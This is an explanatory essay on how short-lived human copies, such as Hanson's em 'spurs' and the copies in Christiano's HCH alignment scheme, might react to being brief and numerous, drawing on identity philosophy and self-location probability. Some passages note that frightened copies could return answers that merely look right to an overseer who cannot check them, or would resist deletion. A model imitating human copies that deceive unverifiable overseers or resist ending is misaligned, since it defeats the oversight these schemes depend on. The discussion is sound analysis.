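# How a Human Copy Would React to Knowing It Is Short-Lived and One of Many

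## What a short-lived human copy is and why its state of mind matters

A short-lived human copy is a hypothetical person who begins with all of someone else's memories, works for an hour or a day, and then ends. The idea appears in forecasts of what would happen if computers could run human minds. It also appears in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, where it helps define a good answer to a hard question. Both uses require very many copies of one person, the original, and assume that the copies will work about as willingly and honestly as the original would. Whether they would depends on how a person would react to learning that he is a copy, that he has until the evening, and that perhaps a billion others are in the same position.

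### Emulations and spurs

The most direct way to get a copy would be an emulation, a computer model of one particular human brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls such a model an "em", assumes that ems are cheap to make, and applies standard economics and social science to the resulting world. Anyone with blank hardware could duplicate an em. The new em would start with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the old one, and the two would diverge from then on.

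Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that starts at the beginning of a workday and retires or ends by the close of that day. Many spur tasks take an hour as the spur experiences it. Hanson expects ems to typically run at about a thousand times human speed, so that hour would pass in 3.6 seconds on an ordinary clock. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns anything lasting from the task. Hanson expects them to do most of the work in an em economy.

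Some of the uses he describes depend heavily on the spur's good faith. For example, one em may want to convince another of something but be unable to reveal the evidence. Each sends a spur into a sealed "safe", where the two spurs talk. A single bit comes out, indicating whether the second em's spur was convinced. The secret is secure only if neither spur leaves, so the exchange has no value unless a spur that is about to end reports honestly.

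Retiring is a different prospect for a copy than ending, because a retired em keeps running at a slow speed that costs very little. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, likewise describes temporary copies that run fast and then retire. Hanson thinks ems would, rightly or not, regard the end of a spur less as a death than as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. In his forecast, though, competition leaves most of the wages to the thousand or so most productive families of copies, and these would presumably not include people who could not bear to make spurs or to be one. If someone copies a single volunteer, no such competition has selected for a person who can accept being a spur.

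### What exists in 2026

No one can make a spur today. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. By that standard, no one can yet emulate even a fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported 91% "behavior accuracy" from the fly's wiring diagram and a very simple model of the neuron. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains neuroscientists' objection that the brain model only selects among a few behaviours, while separate, pre-trained controllers carry out the walking and grooming. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce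 much the same video.

Researchers have progressed faster at mapping brains than at emulating them. In September 2026 Google and its partners published a map of the complete brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the largest brain map to date. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece as of the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away.

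Stanford's Digital Brain Project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The recordings will come from roughly 100 people over five years, so the model will not be a copy of any one of them. One of the project's main instruments is functional MRI, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too coarse for emulation because it cannot resolve single neurons.

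The estimate of a few decades could be too long. Karnofsky agrees that such people "certainly aren't possible today", but he argues that advanced AI could speed up science enough to make them possible sooner. Brain mapping shows some sign of this. Automated tracing has helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work.

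### Humans Consulting HCH

The alignment version of the idea began as a definition, so it does not depend on brain scanning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first posted it in January 2016. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered the definition as the best precise statement he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems.

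In a comment on Christiano's text, Vaniver gave an example of how the copies would divide the work. Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture. He cannot prove it, but he could if he had three smaller results, A, B and C, so he puts each to the machine as a separate question. A fresh copy of Hugh receives A and nothing else. He cannot prove it directly, so he splits it into Aa, Ab and Ac. Another fresh copy receives Aa, proves it, writes down the proof, and is finished. The copy working on A combines this proof with whatever came back on Ab and Ac (perhaps a disproof, perhaps an admission of no progress) and sends his result to the top. Copies in different branches never meet, and Vaniver pointed out that they might prove the same result thousands of times. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, added that the scheme has to freeze each person while he waits for answers. He also noted that HCH is a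 family of schemes that differ in which human they use and how long each copy may think.

Christiano defined some versions that someone might actually build:

- HCHᴾ replaces the perfect copy with a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which looks for the output that a human would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ.
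- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a market's prediction of what the human would say.

None of them can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it is built on. Christiano's hunch was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match that capability and that the other two probably could not.

There is also a "strong" HCH, which Zhu (2018) describes in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* as a tree whose members can talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory. Ought, a research group that studied how to divide up questions, adds follow-up messages in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The asker can question a copy further after it has answered, or return to an earlier state of that copy and ask something else, as often as she likes. A copy in this arrangement stops after each answer and cannot know whether anyone will resume it or from which point.

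An unlimited tree has a technical flaw. If a copy may pass a question down unchanged, the definition no longer fixes a single answer. A commenter called cousin_it gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would satisfy the definition perfectly well. Christiano agreed that ruling out such solutions takes extra work. A tree of fixed depth avoids the flaw, and cousin_it proposed one to make the discussion concrete: each person has one day to think and ten queries to the next level, with ten levels in total. Counting the copy at the top, the tree contains

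1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 copies.

Each copy lives for only a day, but together the copies do about 3 million person-years of thinking. A billion of them, nine in every ten, are on the bottom level and have no copies below them to ask. If each copy sends all ten of its questions at the same time, the answer arrives after about ten days at ordinary human speed.

Christiano guessed that the hardest problem such a tree could solve was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", provided that messages could include pointers (short references to longer material). He said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was doubtful, because one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at various depths of the tree. Nobody answered in the thread. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, doubted that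 the tree could do more than give the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. Zhu partly shares these doubts. He thinks the weak version would struggle with tasks that need a lot of accumulated knowledge, and he suggests that the shared memory of strong HCH could supply it, with the people in the tree working rather like ants in a colony. These writers disagree about whether difficult thought can be divided into day-sized pieces, but they all assume that each Hugh will spend his day on the piece he receives.

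Kennaway also asked, "Does Hugh^n know he's Hugh^n?" If the chain stops at some level n, the Hugh there must answer without the machine, although the Hugh above him, with the same mind, used it. Something has to make him act differently. Vaniver answered that questions get smaller on the way down, and that Hugh could attach a count of how many times he and his copies had already divided the question. Either would give the copy information about itself. A man who remembers sitting down to prove a famous conjecture, and now sees a fragment labelled "level 9", can work out roughly what he is. In cousin_it's tree, he can also work out that a hundred million people are reading a label just like his. The members of a working tree are therefore likely to learn some of the truth even if nobody sets out to tell them.

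### Why a copy's reaction would spoil the answer

HCH is useful only as a stand-in for what a person would conclude after long and careful thought. Christiano's hopes for it apply when the human is "suitably prudent and wise", and Hugh may be both on an ordinary day at his desk. But if a copy of him is frightened, sees no reason to bother, or resents whoever put him there, his answer will reflect that. The copy above him can't easily tell, because he sees only the text that comes back.

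Combining answers from many copies would not solve the problem, because copies of one person in near-identical situations do not err independently. Zhu lists "reliability amplification" among the parts of Christiano's programme. This means combining answers that are right, say, 80% of the time into answers that are right almost always. If the errors are independent, a majority of eleven such answers to a yes-or-no question is right about 99% of the time. But if learning the truth makes Hugh give up after an hour, it will probably make most of the Hughs do the same, and a vote among them will select the careless answer.

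The alignment researcher Wei Dai gives a more general reason for concern. Machine-learning systems can do well on inputs like those in their training and fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and he argues that human values probably have the same weakness. They developed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range a person's judgements may be close to arbitrary. He calls the resulting failures "human safety problems". One reply is that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, which has served humanity well in surroundings quite unlike those it evolved in. Wei Dai accepts that such reasoning may reach correct judgements given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but a copy with one day and a text channel lacks both. His example of a human whose judgement he would trust more than usual is an emulation in a familiar and supportive virtual environment,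 with company. Vladimir Slepnev has pointed out that even this person might conclude that he is probably in a simulation, and behave differently as a result.

One objection to all this is that nobody plans to put people in the tree. Zhu writes that HCHs "should not be visualized as having humans in the box". Christiano's practical proposal, iterated amplification, starts from a weak but well-behaved AI assistant. Many copies of the assistant work together on a task, forming a team that is slower but more capable than a single copy. The developers train a new assistant with that team as its overseer, then repeat the process with the new assistant. The training combines imitation with a good deal of reward for behaviour that the overseers approve of, so the resulting assistant need not have a human's feelings about ending.

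The question arises again whenever a model has to imitate a person. HCHᴾ is by definition a prediction of what a human would say, and what a human says depends on their situation. If the model predicts what Hugh would say as the nth copy in a tree, a more accurate prediction will contain more of his reaction to being a copy, whether or not the model feels anything. If it predicts what Hugh would say at his desk, it leaves out that reaction, along with any adjustment he would make for working on one fragment of a larger question. Choosing which of the two to train on is partly a decision about disclosure.

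A less accurate model raises a different problem, because it may invent what it doesn't know about the person. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. No diary records how its author reacted to learning that he was a copy with an hour to run, so the model would have to invent his reaction, and there would be no record to check it against.

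### Four things a copy might learn

A person told "You are a short-lived copy" learns several things at once, and people may react differently to each. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions one at a time, in living people.

| What the copy learns | Research that bears on it | What a designer could change |
|---|---|---|
| It will end soon | Reactions to reminders of death (mortality salience); goals when people feel that little time is left (time horizon); cooperation in a known last round (end-game effects) | How long each copy runs |
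| It is one of many | Reduced effort in groups (social loafing); weaker duty to act when others could (diffusion of responsibility) | How many copies there are, and whether their tasks overlap |
| Nobody will remember what it goes through | How people treat experiences that they expect to forget | Whether a record or memory reaches the original |
| It has no later self | Honesty and patience in people who feel cut off from the person they will become (future self-continuity) | Whether the copy ends, retires or can resume |

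These facts don't always occur together. A patient whose sedative blocks memory will not remember the operation but will wake up afterwards. A retired spur has a later self, although the original remembers nothing of its day. Someone with a terminal illness will end soon but is not one of a billion, and has usually had weeks or months to take in the news. The copy would learn everything at once, in good health, with the original's plans for next week still in mind. No group of living people is in that position, so if we study each fact separately, we may underestimate the effect of all four together or overlook ways they offset one another. For example, a copy who knows that the original will carry on may find its own ending easier to accept than a dying patient does.

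A designer also cannot set the rows of the table independently. The labour in a tree is the number of copies multiplied by the time each one runs, so shorter lives mean more copies for the same work. The 3 million person-years in cousin_it's example would take about 27 billion copies at an hour each. A tree with seven levels, ten queries per copy and a year per copy would need only 1,111,111 copies and would still supply 1.1 million person-years. It would take longer, at least seven years at human speed against ten days, though at Hanson's thousandfold speed the seven years would shrink to less than three days. Fewer, longer lives look safer if the main worry is a copy that panics or sees no point in trying. But a copy who has lived for a year has had time to make friends and plans of its own, and may mind the end much more than one who has lived for an afternoon.

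## What a copy would believe about itself: survival, death and which copy it is

Suppose Hugh agrees to a scan, closes his eyes, and opens them in a small room, where he reads on a screen that he is a copy and will run for an hour. How he spends the hour will depend a good deal on what he thinks happens at the end of it. He may think he is about to die, or that he will go home to dinner as usual, because the original will, and that this is a dull hour he won't remember. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for about seventy years without settling them. Anyone relying on Hugh's answer needs to know which view he could keep believing in that room, whether or not it is true.

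### Parfit's teletransporter and the branch line

The best-known cases come from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In one, a scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the exact state of every cell, then radios the record to Mars. A machine there builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the scanner's button on Earth and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Either the traveller has gone to Mars, or he has died and the replica is somebody else.

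In the branch-line case, a newer scanner does not destroy the traveller's body. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. The traveller is on a "branch line", a short stretch of life that runs alongside the replica's and then ends. This looks almost as bad for him as ordinary death.

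Parfit thought being copied was about as good as ordinary survival. He imagined an operation in which surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be him, and neither has a better claim than the other. It seems to follow that he is neither. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that he had lived, and the other half also surviving can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that, instead of identity, we should care about psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief, and about the overlapping chains they form over time.

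A short-lived copy is also on a branch line, except that here the duplicate ends and the scanned man goes on. Parfit's reasoning does not depend on which of the two is made of the old matter. But the original will know nothing of the copy's hour. Parfit noticed the same gap in his own case and compared it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for a while but erases his memory of the last half-hour before sleep. During that half-hour, the person is on a branch line within his own life. If he solves a problem that has been worrying him, he has to write himself a letter, because he will not remember what he decided. A copy in HCH is in much the same position, since all it leaves behind is the text it sends back.

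By Parfit's measure, the longer a copy has run, the more it loses when it ends. It shares nearly every belief, habit and plan with the original after an hour, but far fewer after a year. Parfit's chains of psychological connection don't make up the difference, because a chain can run forwards or backwards in time but can't run back from the copy to the scan and then forward to the original's later life. A copy can therefore take the most comfort from Parfit's view if it runs only briefly.

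### Views on which the copy is somebody else

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, gave reasons for thinking that a person stays with his body. In "The Self and the Future" (1970) he describes one experiment in two ways. In one version, two people exchange memories and characters, and each must say beforehand which body should receive a large sum of money and which should be tortured. It seems sensible to send the money to the body that will have your memories. In the other version, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after replacing your memories with someone else's. You would still be afraid, although this is just one side of the same exchange. In the 1950s Williams had also argued that if two men woke up with Guy Fawkes's memories, they could not both be Fawkes, so having the memories cannot be enough to make either of them Fawkes.

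An emulation has no part of Hugh's body. If staying the same person requires keeping the same body, the person in the room is not Hugh. That person remembers Hugh's life but didn't live it, and his own life will last only the hour.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick allowed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person could survive as a copy. On his theory, a later person is you if he is your "closest continuer", meaning that he developed out of you, is close enough to what you were, and is closer than anyone else. While the original is alive in his own body, he is the closest continuer and the copy is not Hugh. But Hanson expects the first brain scans to be destructive. If the scan kills the original and the operators start one emulation, that emulation is Hugh. If they start two at the same instant, the two tie and neither is Hugh. A copy who accepted this theory might need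 to know whether the original was alive, or whether the operators had started another copy at the same instant, before he could say whether his own life was an hour long or forty years.

On a simpler view, every copy is a new person from its first moment, whatever happens to the original. A LessWrong post, *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, describes a man who has his brain scanned before rafting on lava and then dies in an accident. If consciousness has a physical location, as the post argues, the saved copy does nothing for the man who died. On this view, the copy in the room might decide that he owes nobody an hour's work, because somebody else agreed to the arrangement. Or he might decide that he is losing very little, because the holiday he remembers booking was never going to be his.

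At the other extreme, Karnofsky writes in *What counts as death* that he thinks of his past and future selves as, in a deep sense, other people whom he cares about. In his view, new selves constantly replace him, and he would be content to be vaporised if a copy appeared elsewhere. This attitude doesn't quite cover a copy at the end of its hour. Karnofsky's replacement would remember everything up to the moment he was vaporised, but the original shares the copy's memories only up to the scan. To be calm about ending, the copy would have to care about the original in the way Karnofsky cares about his future selves.

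### Whether ending is like forgetting a party

In a 2016 blog post called "Is Forgotten Party Death?", Hanson argues that people already accept something like a spur's end. Someone goes to a party and, because of a pill or too much drink, remembers nothing of it afterwards. Hardly anyone would say that a person died that night. Hanson compares this with an em that makes a spur, which does some work and ends. A reply on the blog Nintil goes through his argument step by step.

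He connects them with an intermediate case. The party is far away, and the guest travels there, has his evening and forgets it. The same evening can also be described as the em going into storage, a spur spending the evening far away and ending, and the stored em waking up. In both versions someone wakes with no memory of the evening. If the forgotten party was not a death, it is hard to see why the spur's end should be one.

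Nintil replied that the two halves of the middle case differ because the travelling guest is one continuous line, while the stored em involves two lines, one of which stops. It added that your brain stays relatively constant over time, so it is plausible to think of yourself as separate from any copies you make, and that you do not share a consciousness with them.

This reply works well for people with brains but less well for emulations. Suppose a computer saves an em's state at nine o'clock, runs the em until ten, and then overwrites it with the saved state. This is close to the case of the forgotten party. With a spur, the saved state instead starts up on the machine next door while the first machine goes blank. In both cases the same mind resumes at the same moment in the same condition. Only the hardware differs, and Hanson's ems can change hardware whenever they want to run at another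 speed. So anyone who thinks the spur dies must either attach great importance to the hardware or accept that the overwritten em lost just as much.

It isn't absurd to say that the overwritten em lost just as much, because overwriting removes more than ordinary forgetting does. A man who forgets a night of heavy drinking still has the same brain. He wakes up with a headache, and he may feel uneasy about a friend without remembering that they quarrelled. Overwriting leaves no such traces of the em's hour.

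Pruss (2015), in *Personal identity memory and fission*, supports part of Hanson's comparison. If memory is what makes someone the same person over time, a forgotten dream splits the sleeper in two. The dreamer and the person who wakes up both have at least some of the memories of the person who went to bed, but the person who wakes up doesn't remember the dream. If splitting killed people, nobody would survive a night of forgotten dreams, so Pruss concludes that a memory theorist should not think it kills. This is more reassuring for the person who went to bed than for the dreamer, whose branch ends on waking. A short-lived copy is in the dreamer's position, with the added disadvantage of knowing when it will end.

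A Hacker News commenter called AgentME suggested a series of small steps from merging to deletion. If the copy and the original merged at the end of the task, and the resulting person had both sets of memories, the copy should have no fear of death. If there were too many memories to keep, the copy's memory could be reset to how it was at the scan just before the merger. The copy would then bring no memories that the original lacks, so skipping the merger seems to make no difference. But in AgentME's version half of the merged body comes from the copy, so even someone who agrees with Williams could say that the copy partly survives a merger, which it would not do if it were deleted.

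Unlike the party guest, the copy does not wake up in the morning. For the comparison to hold anyway, four things would have to be true. Carrying on in the same brain or machine would have to be unimportant in itself. The original would have to count as the copy's own future even though he spent the hour doing something else. The designer can help a little by keeping the original asleep while the copy works, as in Hanson's middle case. The stretch of life lost would have to be short enough to give up without much regret, which is plausible for an hour but much less so for a year. The copy would also have to be able to look forward to the original's morning as if it were his own. This last condition is psychological and could fail even if the others held.

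In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky wrote a scene in which comparing the copy's end to sleep fails to reassure it. You order a temporary copy to help with a deadline, only half listening to the company's explanation, and wake up in a hotel room to a video call from yourself. "I didn't want to BE the copy!" you protest. The other you, reading from the company's notes, offers dinner at your favourite restaurant and says that you will then go to sleep and wake up as usual, minus one day's memories. When you still think this might be dying, the other you offers a slow retirement, and finally a permanent life as your identical twin. Karnofsky made the customer inattentive for dramatic effect and expects that most people would think it through beforehand. But the copy in the scene understands the comparison with sleep and has no answer to it, and is still unconvinced.

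### What people believe about copies

Philosophers are divided, but more lean towards death than survival. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 40% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that Parfit's teletransporter kills the traveller, and about 35% thought he survives. For replacing a brain with a digital emulation, the figures were about 54% for death and 27% for survival. A philosopher in that 54% who woke up as an emulation would have to conclude that he had never been the person he remembered being. Neither question was about a copy that ends while its original lives on.

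People outside philosophy may be more willing to accept that one person can be in two places at once, which philosophers commonly assume is impossible. *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (Weaver and Turri, 2018) tested this assumption in a series of studies. Participants read stories about duplication and consistently judged that the same person existed in both places. If Hugh thinks like them, he can regard both himself and the original as Hugh, which is roughly what Hanson needs. However, the participants were judging characters in a story, and someone who agrees that Hugh is in two places can still care very much which of those places he himself is in.

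Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* points out that the ems who share Hanson's view will tend to be the ones who volunteer. But selecting people by their views on identity would help only if those views still guided their feelings when they were about to be ended.

### Whether the belief calms anyone

Parfit said his own death seemed less bad to him once he stopped believing that personal identity is a deep, separate fact. But he expected never to lose the old belief completely. When he looked down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, he was afraid even though he knew he was safe, and he thought he would feel much the same about pressing the teletransporter's button.

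Buddhists hold that no self lasts through a life, and that seeing this should take away the fear of death. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues looked for this calming effect in people who had studied the doctrine in their religious training. They gave questionnaires to Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

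The monastics certainly professed the doctrine. Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 to 100. Americans averaged 79 and the monastics 6. Every monastic answered zero for five years ahead, and 95% of them ticked the absence of a lasting self as a reason not to fear death.

The monastics were nevertheless the most afraid of losing the self. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored 5.74 for fear of self-annihilation, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Buddhist scholars scored 2.23 when they answered as a good Buddhist should. In a second task, participants could keep a medicine that would extend their own life by six months or give it to a stranger, whose life it would extend by a different period. Among the monastics, 72% would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared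 with 26% to 34% of the Hindus and Americans.

The paper's abstract describes this as a greater fear of death, which is too broad. The questionnaire also covered other fears, such as the effect on one's family and punishment in the hereafter, and the monastics' overall score was about the same as most other groups'. But self-annihilation is the fear that matters for a copy. In another of Karnofsky's sketches, a woman who has gone digital lists what frightens her about death: nobody like her would be left in the world, her plans would come to nothing, and the people who love her would lose her. The original's survival prevents all three for a copy too. That leaves the end of the copy's own stream of experience to fear, and the monastics' doctrine gave them no apparent protection against that fear.

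Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics keep a strong sense of being the same person because, like everyone else, they remember their past and imagine their future from the inside. They note that Buddhists distinguish the belief in a self, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at a self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. A copy would have all of the original's memories and could clearly imagine next week, so it should have the same sense of continuing, however much philosophy it had read.

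The study compared groups that differ in many ways besides doctrine, so it cannot show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid. Lay Tibetans also tended to deny a core self, and they feared losing it about as much as American Christians did. Some of the questions were about the destruction of "the self", a phrase that may have a special meaning for monks, but the medicine task did not use it and its results pointed the same way. The monastics also lacked one comfort that Hugh has, which is a living original who remembers the same childhood. They believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, but a reborn person does not usually remember the previous life.

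The 95% figure is probably the most useful one for someone choosing whom to copy. Nearly all the monastics counted the doctrine as a reassurance, yet as a group they were still the most frightened. A volunteer may be sincere when he says he finds Parfit comforting, and his copy may still panic.

### Working out which copy one is

So far Hugh has known that he is a copy. If nobody tells him, he has to work it out. Philosophers call this a problem of self-location. Adam Elga gives the standard example in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, safe in a fortress on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture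 him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

The general rule is that people who know they are in the same world and in indistinguishable states should give equal credence (degree of belief) to being each of them. With N copies and one original,

P(I am the original) = 1/(N + 1).

The chance of being the original is a half with one copy and 1% with 99 copies. With the 1,111,111,111 copies in cousin_it's tree, and an original who can't be told apart from them, it is less than one in a billion. Hugh's memories don't help him tell whether he is the original, because every copy has them too.

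Elga supports the rule with a thought experiment. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes up, he could be Al or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed either way. His credence in heads should be 10%. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the duplication happens whether the coin lands heads or tails. Elga's controversial claim is that it should also stay at 10% if he learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. The two conditional claims imply that "tails and I am Al" is exactly as likely as "tails and I am the duplicate". Each therefore gets half of the 90% credence in tails, or 45%. The two heads possibilities get 5% each, so his credence in being Al should be 50%.

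To defend the controversial claim, Elga imagines that the coin decides who wakes up: Al if it lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knows no more about the coin than Al did the night before, he says, and so should stay at 10%. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this is circular. A little algebra brings out the problem. Suppose Al would have given credence p to being Al before learning who stays awake. On finding himself awake, his credence in heads should be

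0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)),

which equals 10% only if p is already a half. If he trusts his memories completely, p is 1 and he should be certain of heads. Elga thinks it would be ridiculous for Al to wake up and announce with relief that he had made it. Most people will probably agree with him, but then the conclusion rests on that intuition more than on the coin.

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that rules of this kind confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone who has no idea which of two people he is does not know that the odds are even, as he would when tossing a fair coin, and he may have no definite probability for either possibility. If Weatherson is right, a reasonable copy need not accept the probability 1/(N + 1), and a designer cannot count on Hugh to accept it.

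The rule also applies only while the copies and the original really are indistinguishable, and a working tree would soon end that. Suppose that everyone wakes up in the same kind of room and then reads a question. Let a be the chance that the original would get that particular question and b the average chance that a copy would. Starting from equal credence, Hugh's probability of being the original is now

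a / (a + Nb).

With a thousand copies, if the question is equally likely to reach anyone, the probability that Hugh is the original is still 1/1,001. If the question is a famous conjecture, 500 times as likely to go to the original as to any given copy, the probability rises to a third. But if it reads "Show that the bound in part (b) of the lemma also holds when n is odd", and Hugh knows that the original receives only whole problems, then a is zero. He is certainly a copy, and not the one at the top of the tree. He knows he won't be going home, but he may still be unsure which copy he is, since many others could be reading the same sentence.

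A copy's uncertainty about its situation can be useful to a designer. If Hugh thinks there is an even chance that he is the original, he has a reason to work carefully, because careless work may damage his own reputation tomorrow. Hanson expects a related doubt to keep ems honest. They agree to occasionally enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation suspects that it is in one and is especially loyal and reliable. But others can weaken this effect by adding copies of their own. Elga admits he is somewhat uncomfortable that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his fortress with hundreds of brains in states matching his own, each facing torture if it surrendered. His enemies could respond by making thousands, which he could counter with millions.

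To keep Hugh unsure whether he is a copy, a designer would have to seat the original in an identical room and give him fragments of lemmas too. With one or two copies, this might justify taking up the original's afternoon. With more than a few dozen, Hugh will be nearly certain that he is a copy whatever the room looks like, and the designer can only tell him or let him work it out.

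## Choosing the person, the moment of copying and the prior agreement

If Hugh is going to find out that he is a short-lived copy, a designer can at least look for someone to copy who will take it well. This search is much easier than ordinary hiring. Suppose only one person in a thousand could work calmly through an hour he knew to be his last. An employer who wanted a thousand such workers would have to screen about a million people. Someone who can copy people needs to find only one, and screening 3,000 candidates gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

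### The selection argument

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) applies this reasoning to a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and doesn't mind whether there are more of her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Even if most lawyers refused, the few who agreed could keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

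Hanson thought attitudes to death would spread in the same way. Some emulations would refuse to make a copy that would probably fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. Others would see losing such a copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party, and their copies would come to outnumber everyone else's.

A market would correct some mistakes, because customers would stop renting copies that panicked. A designer with a single project has to rely on tests, and it is hard to test for something rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidates are suitable, and a test passes 99% of suitable people and only 1% of unsuitable ones. It would pass 99 suitable people and 999 unsuitable ones, so only about one in eleven of those who pass would be suitable. A wrong choice would also do more damage than an ordinary bad hire, because copies of the same person would fill every position. Asking people how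 they would feel is probably much less accurate than this hypothetical test, given how frightened the Tibetan monastics were despite their doctrine.

The obvious remedy is to make trial copies. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan proposed a harsh version of this on Econlib (2016). Employers could create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and threaten all later copies with torture if they fell short of the standard the first ones reached. Caplan was predicting what employers would do, not recommending it. A designer could make a few dozen copies without threatening them, to see how they react to learning that they are short-lived and each one of many.

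### Docile workers and superorganisms

Caplan thinks Hanson did not take the selection argument far enough. In a review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he pointed out that Hanson predicts ems' behavior from how people typically behave, yet says only a tiny, hand-picked group will be copied. Caplan argued that employers would surely pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong.

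In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allowed that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but he thought extreme submission implausible. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He also argued that threats of pain are useful only for routine physical work, and that people who have to think carefully or take initiative need other motives.

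Caplan replied to Hanson that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. But a test shows whether a bomb works, and Caplan says that threats work best when the employer knows what each worker can achieve. The person who receives an answer in HCH usually can't check it, so a frightened copy would have good reason to send back something that only looks right.

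Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected selection to go beyond docility and produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when the emulation was working best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that moment and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour.

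The method requires enormous numbers of copies to accept deletion, and self-interested emulations would rather escape. But where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let groups that accept deletion outbid everyone else and become most of the population. Frequent deletion would also keep a group united, because no copy would live long enough for experience to change its loyalties.

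In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that the benefits of such close agreement would outweigh the drawbacks. If every worker is a brief copy of one central em, the group may have no way to combine what different copies learn in different jobs. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also thought that property rights and contracts could supply most of the benefits. Before being copied, a person can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its own expenses. Finding people who accept such terms peacefully would take some selection, but much less than finding people devoted to a group.

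Hanson's reply is encouraging for a designer who has no competitors to outbid, because the volunteer need not be devoted to anyone and only has to put up with an hour in a room. But the copy has to keep accepting the contract once it is the one in the room.

### How selection could change the answers

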